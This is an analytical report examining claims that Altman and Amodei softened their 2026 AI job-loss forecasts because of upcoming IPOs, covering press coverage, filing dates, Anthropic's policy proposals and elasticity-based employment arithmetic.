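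Rogelberg spends most of the article on the idea that AI may lead to more work rather than less. Her main example is David Solomon, the chief executive of the bank Goldman Sachs, who had never predicted mass unemployment. In an essay for the New York Times, he argued that the United States has a long record of creating new jobs when technology disrupts old ones. He noted that civilian employment has grown by 145% since 1962, and cited Goldman research finding that building data centres has added 200,000 jobs since 2022. But population growth accounts for part of the 145%, and 200,000 jobs is about one in 800 of the country's total. The 200,000 are also construction jobs, whereas Altman and Amodei had been talking about office jobs.

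Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, made a similar argument in reply to Solomon. He wrote that anyone who had foreseen decades ago how much faster office work would become would have expected no jobs to be left, yet the opposite happened. His explanation was essentially the Jevons paradox. Slok applied it to customer service, writing that "Lower cost per interaction does not mean fewer interactions." That may well be true, but it doesn't follow that companies will need as many employees. If customers ask three times as many questions because answers cost less, a company still needs fewer people if software handles more than two-thirds of the questions.

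If Solomon, Levie and Slok are right, Altman and Amodei had a good reason, unrelated to selling shares, to soften their forecasts. Rogelberg seems to find the three persuasive, since she writes that business leaders and economists were approaching a consensus on why AI could help workers. Most of the article therefore supports a different explanation from the one its headline hints at.

She also includes an example that counts against the suggestion in the headline. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had predicted that AI could automate most white-collar work within 18 months. Microsoft, which owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, has been a listed company for decades, yet one of its senior executives made a forecast at least as alarming as Amodei's.

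Rogelberg did not mention that Solomon's bank, Goldman Sachs, had a financial stake in OpenAI's IPO. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026), published six days before her article, Goldman and Morgan Stanley were working on OpenAI's filing. Goldman was also a candidate for a leading role in Anthropic's IPO. If a coming share sale is a reason to doubt Altman's optimism, it is also a reason to doubt Solomon's, because his bank would earn fees from the sale. Solomon had been making his argument since at least late 2025, so he didn't invent it for the sale. But Rogelberg described the three men's records as "two reversals and a vindication" and hinted at a financial motive only for the two who had changed their tone.

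### Where the article was inaccurate

Rogelberg opens by claiming that both chief executives were now "admitting they were wrong". Altman did admit he was wrong about the pace of job losses, but Amodei made no such admission in anything she quoted. Her evidence is his remark earlier that month that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. He was describing how automation might work and didn't refer to his own forecast. The remark is also compatible with that forecast, because if every worker produces ten times as much, an employer needs all of them only if customers want ten times as much.

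Fortune had reported the same remark more carefully three weeks earlier. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, correctly gave the forecast as half of entry-level white-collar work. Rogelberg dropped "entry-level", which made Amodei's old position seem more extreme and his apparent change of mind seem larger. Rogelberg also left out a caveat that Lichtenberg had reported. Amodei had qualified the optimistic theory almost as soon as he raised it, because AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause a "big disruption".

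Lichtenberg asked why Amodei's tone had changed. He suggested that either new evidence had changed Amodei's mind or talk of a "bloodbath" had become too damaging socially and politically, particularly while Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon and facing difficult regulation. He did not suggest an IPO as a reason, although Bloomberg had reported in March that Anthropic was considering one. Rogelberg's article therefore contained no new evidence about Amodei's motives. The main change since 5 May was that OpenAI's plans had leaked, which put share sales in the news.

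She was fairer to Altman, keeping his "it still may", and she cited the Yale Budget Lab's findings. But she wrote that the displacement he feared "simply hasn't materialized", which goes further than he did. She also quoted "pretty wrong" without the "roughly right" that came before it in Reuters' account. On its own, the remark sounds more like a general admission of error, and less like the view of someone who still thinks his product will do what he said it would.

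### What the public knew about the IPOs on 26 May

Several news organisations had reported the IPO plans, and OpenAI's went back furthest. Reuters wrote in October 2025 that the company might seek a valuation of $1 trillion and raise at least $60 billion. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion privately at a valuation of $852 billion.

On 20 May, Wang (2026), in *OpenAI aiming for speedy IPO, source says, as market awaits SpaceX filing*, reported for Reuters that OpenAI would submit a confidential draft filing within weeks and hoped to list as early as September. Two days earlier, OpenAI had defeated a lawsuit by Elon Musk that threatened its existence. Wang relied on one unnamed source. Bloomberg also cited one person familiar with the plan, who said OpenAI might file as soon as Friday 22 May but that the timing was uncertain. The Wall Street Journal also reported the plan, according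 to Music Business Worldwide's summary, *OpenAI preparing to file for IPO within days*.

Altman was evidently thinking about an IPO that week. *The big questions looming over OpenAI’s trillion-dollar IPO* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that he had told staff filing for an IPO was different from being ready for one. It was unclear how much he personally stood to gain. He had said he owned no OpenAI shares directly, and later clarified in court that he had a passive stake through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run.

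Less was public about Anthropic. On 27 March, Bloomberg's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) described early talks with banks. On 12 May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise $30 Billion at $900 Billion Value* (2026) reported on a private funding round that the company had not yet agreed to. Two days after Rogelberg's article, Anthropic closed a larger version of that round, raising $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, according to Roytburg's *What's rarer than a unicorn?* (2026). It submitted its draft S-1 on 1 June and announced the submission the same day (Anthropic, 2026).

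Rogelberg's "reportedly preparing" was therefore a fair description of both companies. Her "$1 trillion", which she did not attribute to anyone, was less exact. For OpenAI it was a target about 17% above the price investors had last paid, and for Anthropic it rounded up a figure still under negotiation.

OpenAI's IPO plans go back far enough to weaken arguments based on the timing of Altman's remarks. If an IPO was a real prospect from October 2025, he was anticipating one when he said nearly everything he said in the following months, including his February remark that it would be "very hard to outwork a GPU" and his March warning of a "painful adjustment". A listing could still have affected him more as it got closer, but that is a narrower claim than the headline's, and it depends on what he knew about the schedule at each point.

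### When OpenAI filed

Accounts of OpenAI's filing date conflict, which matters a little because Altman may have spoken in Sydney before or after his company formally began the process. Market Briefs' *Sam Altman Just Walked Back His Biggest AI Prediction* (2026), a newsletter article from 27 May, contradicts itself on the date. Its summary put his comments weeks before OpenAI was "set to file", while the main text said the company had filed "last Friday", 22 May, and credited CNBC. A day later, Roytburg still expected the filing within weeks.

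OpenAI confirmed that it had filed for an IPO but did not say exactly when. In a short notice dated 8 June, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "recently submitted" the document and was announcing this because it expected a leak. investingLive (2026) then gave the submission date as 22 May, but Fox LA's *OpenAI files for IPO, joins SpaceX and Claude-maker Anthropic in race to* (2026) reported that the company filed on Monday, 8 June. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic* (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026) gave no submission date in its text, though its headline fits 8 June better.

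The 8 June date seems to be that of the announcement rather than the filing, since a company would hardly write "recently" about something it had done that day. The 22 May date is plausible, but Bloomberg's source had given it in advance as the earliest possible date, so some outlets may have reported a forecast as fact. Roytburg's report doesn't rule out 22 May, because she could have missed a confidential filing. Whichever date is right, Altman spoke to Comyn within about two weeks of the filing and would have known roughly where the process stood.

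Altman may not have been in a hurry to list, however. OpenAI added in its notice that it had not decided on timing and that "it may be a while", because some of what it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company. The idea that he was adjusting his message for an imminent share sale therefore fits what reporters had heard in May better than what the company said in June.

### How the hint became a motive

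Like Rogelberg, Schneid brought up the IPO on 26 May, writing in TIME. TechCentral, a South African technology site, did so too, under the subheading "IPO" in its report of the interview. That section mentioned some companies' AI-related job cuts and OpenAI's reported plan to file, without saying how they related to Altman's words. The next day, in *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* for Entrepreneur magazine, Small (2026) wrote that Altman's new outlook "arrives as" OpenAI prepared to file. The wording is neutral, though a reader can still infer a connection.

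TechCentral and Small mentioned only OpenAI's IPO, but Rogelberg also put Amodei in her headline. Two executives softening their tone before a listing look like a pattern rather than a coincidence, which is probably why her version spread so widely. The pairing is also the weakest part of the article, because Amodei doesn't reverse his position in the quotation used to support it.

*Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*, from the AI news site The Decoder, is a summary a few paragraphs long that names Fortune as its source. It opened by saying that the two men had changed their predictions "just in time for billion-dollar IPOs", which is much stronger than "as" because it suggests they had a deadline to meet. The summary also dropped Rogelberg's qualifications. Companies "reportedly preparing" IPOs with an "estimated" valuation became companies "preparing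 IPOs with trillion-dollar valuations". Amodei's forecast, which had already lost "entry-level", became half of "all" white-collar jobs. But the summary ended with evidence that the slump in exposed jobs had begun before ChatGPT, which gave readers a reason other than money for the softer tone.

Human Resource Executive, a trade magazine, published its version on 29 May. HR Tech Feed's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs walk back AI job warnings as IPOs loom* reposted the opening, in which the two men reverse their most alarming predictions "just as their companies prepare for blockbuster IPOs". The phrase "blockbuster IPOs" came from Fortune, but the article attributed the story to "reports", so readers could not tell that the connection between the reversals and the IPOs had started as a headline.

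Business Chief's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs Reverse Stance on AI Layoffs* went further and stated a cause in a subheading, "IPO valuations drive messaging". Its support was unnamed "market analysts" and "financial analysts", who suggested that predictions of mass job losses had become "a liability when courting pension funds and asset managers". Rogelberg's article mentions no such analysts, although much of the rest of Business Chief's article appears to come from it, including the quotations from Solomon, Levie and Amodei. Business Chief also wrongly credited the Yale Budget Lab with a count of technology layoffs that only appears in the sentence before the Yale finding in Fortune. This error makes its anonymous analysts hard to rely on. The last paragraph left open whether the new message reflected "strategic positioning", although the subheading had already asserted that it did.

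The most direct claim came in June, in *Now our tech lords are saying AI won't take everyone's jobs*, published by the conservative news site TheBlaze. Under the heading "It's IPO time", the article argued that the IPOs would "tank" if the public believed the companies were destroying the workforce, and that "as a result" the companies had pulled back from their warnings. It cited no document, source or investor to support that link. But it presented the IPOs as only one of four possible explanations, along with AI's disappointing results at work, public hostility and the high cost of running the models.

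Wallstreetcn's July article also listed several pressures: first the need to tell a good story for an IPO, then public anger, employment data with no sign of a catastrophe, and AI that cost more and did less than its makers had promised. Like TheBlaze, it gave no evidence of how much each had mattered. Such a list is more believable than a single motive but harder to test, since any one item may have had no effect.

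Some writers based the IPO point on the Reuters story and wrote only about Altman. Barrientos's *Sam Altman Walks Back AI Jobs Apocalypse Warning Ahead of IPO Season* described OpenAI as shifting its messaging ahead of its IPO preparations and a revenue target of $280 billion. Gizmodo remarked that there was "no better time to rectify your position" than on the way to an IPO with a valuation of nearly $1 trillion already secured, though the actual valuation was $852 billion.

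Gizmodo also suggested that Altman's earlier warnings had been a way to attract investors, who would want a share in technology that removes labour costs. But if frightening forecasts bring in money, a company about to ask for $60 billion should want more of them, and the article doesn't address this. Perhaps venture capitalists like frightening forecasts and pension funds prefer reassuring ones, but that would need evidence. Without it, the desire for investors' money could explain anything Altman says.

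Market Briefs called a soft message on jobs "a useful one" for a company about to ask the market for that much cash, but conceded that Altman had not linked the two. "He didn't need to", it added. No denial could count against a claim put like that. The newsletter also proposed a sensible test: wait for the IPO papers and see how OpenAI described AI's effect on jobs there. Nobody outside the process could do this in May. Nolan explained that a company that files confidentially does not have to publish its S-1 until 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors.

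### Replies from the companies

None of these articles contains a reply from OpenAI or Anthropic to the suggestion that the IPOs explained the softer tone. Rogelberg quoted neither company on the point and did not say she had asked them for comment.

OpenAI did not immediately respond to Wang. Its closest statement to a response came before her article and concerned only the IPO. When Bloomberg reported the filing plans on 20 May, OpenAI said that it regularly evaluated "a range of strategic options" and that its focus remained on execution. Neither company's June announcement mentioned employment, but little follows from that, because both companies issued them under Rule 135, a US securities rule that narrowly limits what such a notice can contain.

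Silence is weak evidence because lawyers discourage a company with a draft S-1 under review from discussing the offering, whether or not the accusation is true. Amodei did explain his change of emphasis in a June essay. According to Wallstreetcn, he wrote that he had issued his warnings so that policymakers could prepare, that he had not wanted to be a prophet of doom, and that the risk of lasting unemployment remained.

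### Axios and the opposite story

The Axios report of 27 May, which described "warring camps", used the "delighted to be wrong" quotation from Altman that Rogelberg had also used. For Anthropic, though, it relied on Chris Olah's Vatican speech, which Rogelberg did not mention, and left out Amodei's remark about automating 90% of a job. Axios therefore presented the two men as further apart than ever, whereas Fortune had presented them as retreating together.

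Neither choice of evidence was very good. Olah doesn't run Anthropic, and Axios had no new statement from Amodei. Rogelberg quoted Amodei but left out the caveat that made him sound more like Olah. The two reports are easy to reconcile if Anthropic's leaders believed that automation could make people far more productive and might also displace a great many of them.

Olah's speech still fits poorly with the IPO-timing interpretation, because Anthropic submitted its draft S-1 within about a week of it. If the company had decided that talk of mass displacement would frighten investors, one of its founders would probably not have still been talking about it in public. Axios did not mention the IPOs in that article, so its readers had no reason to notice this.

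By the end of June, Axios had moved close to Fortune's account. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) listed Amodei with Altman among the executives who had softened, citing Amodei's recent argument that falling AI costs could create new demand for workers. It said the softer talk came "just before" the two companies were "rumored to go public", although both had announced their filings weeks earlier. The same sentence mentioned a surge of consumer hatred of AI, without saying which had mattered more. The article did not mention Axios' own report of warring camps five weeks before. Amodei had made his hopeful argument before that report, so at least part of the change was in which of his statements Axios chose to use.

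## Anthropic's public position from May to July 2026

Axios could put Amodei in the alarmed camp in May and among the optimists in June because he had made both arguments in a single interview on 5 May. He spoke on stage in Lower Manhattan beside Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, at an event where Anthropic launched AI agents for banks and insurers. Over the next eleven weeks, an Anthropic co-founder, Amodei and the company's head of economics each discussed jobs. In the middle of that period, Anthropic took its first formal step towards an IPO. If Amodei had reversed his position, his later warnings should be weaker than his earlier ones, or absent.

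### The interview with Jamie Dimon

Amodei had picked up his argument about automating 90% of a job from Slok and from Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago. He said the remaining 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Imas as saying that any answer about the economics of advanced AI begins with what becomes scarce. In an office job, that would be the work software still can't do, so people would shift their time to it.

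The tenfold productivity gain he described follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that Amodei also mentioned, according to Lichtenberg. A system can go no faster than its slowest part allows. Suppose a report takes an analyst ten hours, and software can do nine hours of that work instantly. She still needs one hour per report, so she can complete at most ten in the time that one used to take. If she also spends an hour checking the software's work on each report, she completes only five.

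Amodei warned that AI's speed could cause a "big disruption", and he gave other caveats that later accounts of a reversal left out. When the interview turned to a Wall Street Journal report that AI could bring unemployment of 20–30%, he answered, "I don't think anyone knows". In *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei shared a stage for the first time*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes him as saying, "We need to prepare for the pessimistic case". Amodei also said that we should even start to set policy, because policy lags by two to three years. On that estimate, measures begun that month would take effect between mid-2028 and mid-2029, still within the period of his 2025 forecast. Dastin and Li reported for Reuters that he expected AI to expand the software business overall, but that some of today's companies might "completely go bust".

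Amodei said companies can use AI to do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or to do more with the same resources, which "requires creativity". The second option was a good one to recommend to this audience, since financial institutions made up about 40% of Anthropic's top 50 customers. Remarks at a sales event are weak evidence of what a speaker really expects, but he also raised the pessimistic case in front of the same customers, so the setting can't explain everything he said.

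### What a tenfold gain in productivity does to jobs

The optimistic half of Amodei's argument depends on the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century British economist, noticed that total coal use rose after better steam engines reduced the coal needed for a given amount of work. Lichtenberg applies the idea to lawyers. If AI makes a lawyer ten times as productive, legal services get cheaper, more people buy them, and the extra business may keep at least as many lawyers employed as before.

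Whether it does depends on how strongly customers respond to price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If output per worker rises tenfold and the price falls to a tenth of what it was, customers buy 10^*e* times as much. The number of workers needed is then multiplied by 10^*e* ÷ 10, or 10^(*e*−1).

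At *e* = 1, customers buy ten times as much and employment stays the same. At *e* = 0.5, they buy about 3.2 times as much and employment falls by about 68%. At *e* = 1.5, they buy about 32 times as much and employment roughly triples. The same gain in productivity can therefore remove about two-thirds of the jobs in an occupation or roughly triple them, depending on *e*.

The formula assumes that customers receive the whole saving. This would require wages to be the only cost and stay the same, AI to be free, and competition to prevent companies from keeping any of the gain. In practice, companies also have costs such as offices and computing. If staff account for about 55% of the cost of a service, a tenfold rise in their output can cut its price by only about half. The table shows how employment changes when output per worker rises tenfold but the price falls by less than 90%.

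| Fall in price | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −68% | no change | +216% |
| 80% | −78% | −50% | +12% |
| 50% | −86% | −80% | −72% |

If the price fell by 50%, *e* would have to be about 3.3 just to keep employment steady. The Jevons paradox is therefore much harder to achieve for workers than it was for coal. Coal consumption rose as soon as demand grew faster than engine efficiency, and fuel was a large part of an engine's running costs.

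The formula also treats *e* as constant, although people who would buy twice as many tax returns or contracts at half the price may not want ten times as many at a tenth of the price. And it describes a whole market. A single company can do better than the market by taking customers from its rivals, which may partly explain why Kharazian and colleagues saw heavy AI spenders hiring, but the companies in an industry can't all do that at once.

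The formula has two further gaps that matter more for Amodei's forecast. First, it leaves out time. Customers need time to discover new uses for a cheaper service, and workers need time to retrain, but an employer can cut staff in a week. Amodei was warning about this when he remarked on AI's speed. Second, the formula counts workers without regard to seniority. The work that AI leaves to people is probably largely judgement and dealing with clients, and experienced people usually do more of both. Total employment in law could hold steady while firms stopped hiring first-year associates, whose document review is among the easier tasks to automate.

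The argument also assumes that some human work remains. If AI automates 95% of a job instead of 90%, productivity can rise at most twentyfold instead of tenfold. At *e* = 0.5, with the price falling in proportion, job losses grow from 68% to 78%. At *e* = 1.5, the occupation grows even more. But if AI can also do the last 5%, employers need no workers, whatever the elasticity.

Amodei's remark on 5 May therefore meant that people who kept their jobs would produce much more. He did not say that most people would keep their jobs, or estimate how far demand would grow. Fortune in effect called the remark a retraction on 26 May, but that reading requires an assumption about demand that Amodei did not state, and he had questioned the assumption's main condition in the same conversation.

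He had also considered the Jevons paradox before. In January 2026 he published a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". He later said the essay explained why the paradox might fail for AI. His tone on stage in May was warmer than in January, but he had already known the argument, and his objection to it, for months.

### Chris Olah at the Vatican

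On 25 May, the day before Altman's Sydney interview, Olah spoke at the Vatican's presentation of *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. Anthropic posted the text on its website as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (Olah, 2026). Olah listed three questions on which he wanted the Church's help. In discussing the first, the duty to the global poor, he spoke of "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labour "at very large scale".

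If that happened, he said, supporting the people displaced would be "a moral imperative of historic proportions". He considered it even harder to share the gains with the rest of the world, since a handful of wealthy countries develop AI and he knew of no mechanism for doing so. Taxes on San Francisco companies can at least fund support for displaced workers there, but a government in a poor country whose call centres close has no such companies to tax.

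Olah's claim was much weaker than Amodei's of 2025, although Axios wrote that he had "doubled down" on Amodei's rhetoric. He gave no percentage or date, and a person can call something "a real possibility" while thinking it unlikely. He leads the research team that studies the inner workings of Anthropic's models and is not an economist, so his speech is better evidence about what the company was willing to say in public than about the labour market. Anthropic published the full speech and said he was speaking as part of its own effort to widen the conversation about AI.

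Olah also began by admitting that every leading AI company, "including Anthropic", works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He named "the pressure to stay commercially viable" as one of them. This bears on the IPO-timing interpretation, because the journalists who suspected that money was shaping the companies' statements were applying a general point that Olah, an Anthropic founder, had just made to the Pope. He did not say that commercial pressure had changed what Anthropic said about jobs.

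### Amodei's June essay

Anthropic submitted its confidential draft S-1 on 1 June. It said the filing gave it "the option to go public" after the regulator finished its review, and that an offering would depend on market conditions. It had not yet set a price or a number of shares. From then on, anyone at the company who wanted to reassure future shareholders about AI and jobs had a clear reason to do so.

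Nine days later Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay about what governments should do. It covers mandatory safety tests for powerful models, faster drug approval and export controls on chips, among other subjects, and one of its five sections is about the economy. Amodei wrote that he wanted to be "extremely clear" in that section because the subject had attracted so much misunderstanding.

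He called lasting job displacement "undesirable and dangerous" and denied that he was "trying to be a 'prophet of doom'". He wrote that Anthropic tries to help its customers find new sources of revenue for their existing staff instead of only cutting costs. He had described the same choice on stage in May. He also wrote that there was "a decent possibility" that AI would cause "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts, and that this "may be an intrinsic property of the technology" because of how broadly it replicates human thinking.

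In a footnote to that sentence, Amodei wrote that the usual ways in which economies adapt, including the Jevons paradox, "may be overwhelmed by the pace of the technology", and he referred readers to his January essay for the reasons. He gave this explanation of why the optimistic theory might not hold five weeks after he supposedly adopted it.

The June warning is less specific than his 2025 forecast, but the harm it describes could last longer. Its section on jobs gives no deadline and no figure like half of entry-level posts or 10–20% unemployment, and nobody will be able to show that "a decent possibility" was wrong. The 2025 forecast was about how many people would be out of work within a few years, and an economy can recover from that. In June he warned that it might not recover. A reader could fairly call this a change of emphasis, but it is very hard to read it as coming from someone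 who has decided that AI will create more jobs than it destroys.

Amodei also wrote that he rejected "completely" the idea that AI needed "better marketing". He argued that people worried about AI because its risks are real, not because the industry's chief executives had been "insufficiently Panglossian". He named nobody, but Altman had been complaining about tone-deaf chief executives about a month earlier.

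Press reports still presented the essay as part of a retreat. *Anthropic's Amodei Advocates for AI-Related Job Displacement Plan* (2026), which appears to reprint Business Insider's report, described the essay as landing "amid a broader shift in tone". The Chinese technology site IT Home went further in its account of the same report, *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026). It counted Amodei among the executives who no longer dwelt on the risk of unemployment, and attributed to Business Insider the claim that IPO preparations were the reason, though its own headline was that Amodei thought AI might cause large-scale, long-term job losses.

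### What Amodei and Anthropic proposed

Amodei's proposals come in two groups, one for slowing job losses and one for a permanent fall in demand for labour. The first includes better government statistics and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job. Someone who lost a $70,000 job and found one at $50,000 might receive up to $20,000 a year for a time. He also suggested training grants and tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs. He accepted that such policies are inefficient but thought AI's productivity gains would probably cover the cost.

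For the second case, he proposed long-term income support for "a significant fraction of the labor force", such as a universal basic income. Governments could pay for it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, or they could give everyone an investment account. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) led with the tax. Both taxes would take money from the people to whom Anthropic was about to offer shares. This is only weak evidence against the idea that he was writing to please investors, because a company risks almost nothing by proposing something that Congress is unlikely to pass.

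Anthropic published a more detailed plan, the *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), with the essay. It has one set of recommendations for unemployment of about 5%, another for about 10% and a third for disruption beyond that. The framework acknowledges where its evidence is weak. American research suggests that wage insurance pays for itself, because people return to work sooner and pay more tax, but results from Canada and Germany were "less encouraging". According to the framework, tax credits for keeping staff can prop up unproductive companies and attract fraud.

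The investment accounts are the main proposal for the 5% case. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's web summary, explains that the US government already opens such accounts for newborns, but they can hold only index funds. Anthropic wants to extend them to all working-age adults and let the accounts hold stakes in AI companies. It concedes that a slow-growing account does nothing for someone who loses a job next year, so it recommends starting early.

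Anthropic says that if unemployment reached 10%, it would support rules to "manage the pace of displacement" at individual companies. It wants the rules to apply to every company, since one that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. Such rules would limit how quickly Anthropic's own customers could replace people with Claude. The 10% figure is the bottom of the range that Amodei gave Axios in 2025. The company no longer presented it as a prediction and wrote that it could not say how much displacement there would be, but in the same month that it submitted its S-1, it was telling governments to have a plan ready for that level of unemployment.

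Anthropic also made a $200 million commitment, about 0.3% of the $65 billion it had raised two weeks earlier. Fortune (2026) found few details about the commitment at the time.

### McCrory on why unemployment had not risen

In July, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay on X titled "Why hasn't AI increased unemployment?". He states on his profile there that his views are his own, so the essay was not formally the company's position, although he based it on 18 months of the company's research. The podcast episode *Why AI Hasn’t Increased Unemployment, According to Anthropic* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026) includes long passages from it.

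McCrory first argued that any effect ought to be visible by now. About 20% of US companies used AI in at least one part of their business, including 40% of those in the information sector. Yet unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there was roughly one vacancy for every unemployed person. Workers whose tasks were being automated with Claude had not become more likely to be unemployed than others. He concluded that AI had caused "no material increase" in unemployment to date, which is consistent with SIEPR's independent findings.

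His measure of which workers to compare comes from a study that Anthropic published in March. The measure rates a job as more exposed if AI could in theory do its tasks and people actually use Claude for them at work. Full automation counts twice as much as use that merely assists a person. Including actual use is better than asking only what AI could do, because nobody has tried using AI for much of what it could do. But the measure depends on Claude's own traffic, so it wouldn't capture a company replacing its support staff with another firm's chatbot.

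McCrory attributed the absence of an effect to AI being "skill-biased" and "labor-augmenting", meaning it makes human expertise more valuable instead of replacing it. People who know more about their field succeed more often with Claude and recover better when it makes a mistake. After six months, users are more likely to treat Claude as a "thought partner", which he would not expect if it worked well enough alone. He also pointed out that Claude does not systematically handle all the tasks of any occupation in the Department of Labor's catalogue.

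The last point is less reassuring than it seems, because employers don't need to automate a whole job to need fewer people in it. Amodei's example on 5 May was a job with a tenth of its tasks left over, and at an elasticity of 0.5 that occupation would lose two-thirds of its workers. The evidence on expertise is stronger, but it favours experienced workers, and the original forecast was about beginners. McCrory found that hiring of young people in highly exposed jobs had weakened over the past year or so, but he was wary of blaming AI because employers were hiring few people of any kind, which hurts new entrants most.

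His comparison of unemployment rates could miss some of these beginners. US statistics classify unemployed people by the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job doesn't count towards any occupation's unemployment rate.

### Fortune's "rebuttal"

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, opened by calling the essay "a data-driven rebuttal" in "sharp tension" with Amodei's warnings of an imminent bloodbath. He softened this later in the article, writing that McCrory had not proved Amodei "wrong" outright. He added that Amodei had "moderated somewhat" in May and "reescalated" in June. Fortune, which published the article, had reported two months earlier that Amodei was walking back his predictions.

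The contrast between the two men predated the IPO filing. In January, Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) had already set the company's research against its chief executive's forecast, and McCrory had said then that "The future is uncertain". Anthropic had been publishing both reassuring data about the present and grim possibilities for the future for at least half a year, so whichever one a journalist had covered most recently could look like a new position.

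McCrory's essay is mostly about the present, while Amodei's warnings are about what may happen later. Unemployment of 4.2% in June 2026 rules out the fastest version of the 2025 forecast, in which the rate would have reached 10–20% within a year. It also makes a steady decline unlikely. If half of all entry-level white-collar jobs were disappearing evenly over five years, nearly 12% of all such jobs would have gone by late July 2026, and a loss of that size would probably show up in McCrory's data. But if models keep improving quickly and companies are slow to adopt them, most of the losses would come late in the period, and the first year's figures would look much as they did.

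McCrory expected most of AI's effects to lie ahead. At the May briefing he had projected that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over the next decade. In July he put that growth at 2% a year since 2022, compared with 1.6% in the four years before the pandemic. Even if AI caused the whole 0.4-point difference, that would be less than a quarter of the increase he projected. He also warned that AI might begin to automate research, including research on AI, and that his findings about human expertise might then stop being true.

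He comes closest to contradicting Amodei in his one forecast, that AI would not make unemployment "noticeably higher" within the next year, or by July 2027. Amodei's longest deadline is May 2030, so they could both be right, but the unemployment rate would then have to more than double in under three years.

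## Competing explanations for the softer tone

By the time McCrory published his essay in July, journalists were attributing the softer tone to executives across the technology industry, no longer to Altman and Amodei alone. Most of the others they named worked for companies that had been publicly traded for years. An approaching IPO could not explain those executives' softer tone, so reporters and academics suggested other motives.

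### From two executives to an industry

In the same week as the Sydney interview, the news agency AFP grouped Altman with Nvidia's Jensen Huang in a report carried by CTV News, describing both as "stepping back from dire predictions". The day before Altman spoke, Huang had told Channel News Asia that blaming AI for job losses was "just too lazy". He asked how companies could have been "laying people off two years ago because of AI" when AI had become useful only six months earlier. That is a fair objection to what employers said in 2024, but it has little bearing on the layoffs of May 2026.

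Huang had not softened his position. In June 2025 he had already rejected the idea that AI could soon replace half of entry-level office workers (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). Three weeks before the AFP story, he was complaining that apocalyptic warnings could cause shortages of critical workers (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*). AFP also wrote that the companies Altman accused of talking about an apocalypse included "his own". Nothing in his quoted words supports this, and it makes his criticism of a competitor look like an admission about his own company.

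Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman denied that he had changed his mind. He said his February forecast was about tasks, not jobs, according to the Business Insider story *AI leaders are shifting how they talk about AI's job impact* (Griffiths, 2026). The original quotation supports him, since it does say "tasks". But he had given lawyers and accountants as examples, and once software does most of lawyers' tasks, the number who keep their jobs depends on demand, as in Amodei's 90% example.

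*Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario* (Bindley, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal in early July, is the fullest account of the industry's change of tone. The table combines its examples with those above.

| Executive | Earlier position | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Rejected Amodei's forecast in June 2025 | Still rejected it |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | In February 2026, expected AI to automate most white-collar tasks within 12–18 months | In June, said he had not meant jobs |
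| Andy Jassy, Amazon | In 2025, expected AI to shrink Amazon's workforce | In February, spoke of AI's potential to create jobs |
| Jim Farley, Ford | In 2025, expected AI to replace half of US white-collar workers | Ford hired several hundred engineers because of concerns about the quality of automated work |
| Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder | Had a history of predicting new jobs | In June, said AI could cause a labour shortage |

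This is not much of a reversal. Huang and Bezos were already optimists, and Jassy's two statements are compatible, since Amazon could employ fewer people while AI created jobs elsewhere. Jassy also spoke in February, and Altman was still predicting "a painful adjustment" a month later. Of the executives in these stories, only Altman said he had been wrong.

Axios's 30 June report centred on Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, who thought the executives who warned of mass job losses may have been mistaken. Pincus has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Altman endorsed his new book, as Axios disclosed. The podcaster Steve Dowling told Axios that executives were speaking to several audiences. "It's part fundraising", he said, and probably a little ego as well. Those motives could explain frightening predictions as well as reassuring ones.

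### Autor's two reasons and the EY-Parthenon poll

Bindley, who did not mention the IPOs, asked whether executives were trying to win back customers and the public, or whether people now better understood what AI does at work. David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told her that executives might have noticed that the labour market was "genuinely not changing" as fast as they had expected, or realised that it was "simply bad business" to announce that "your great new product will destroy the economy".

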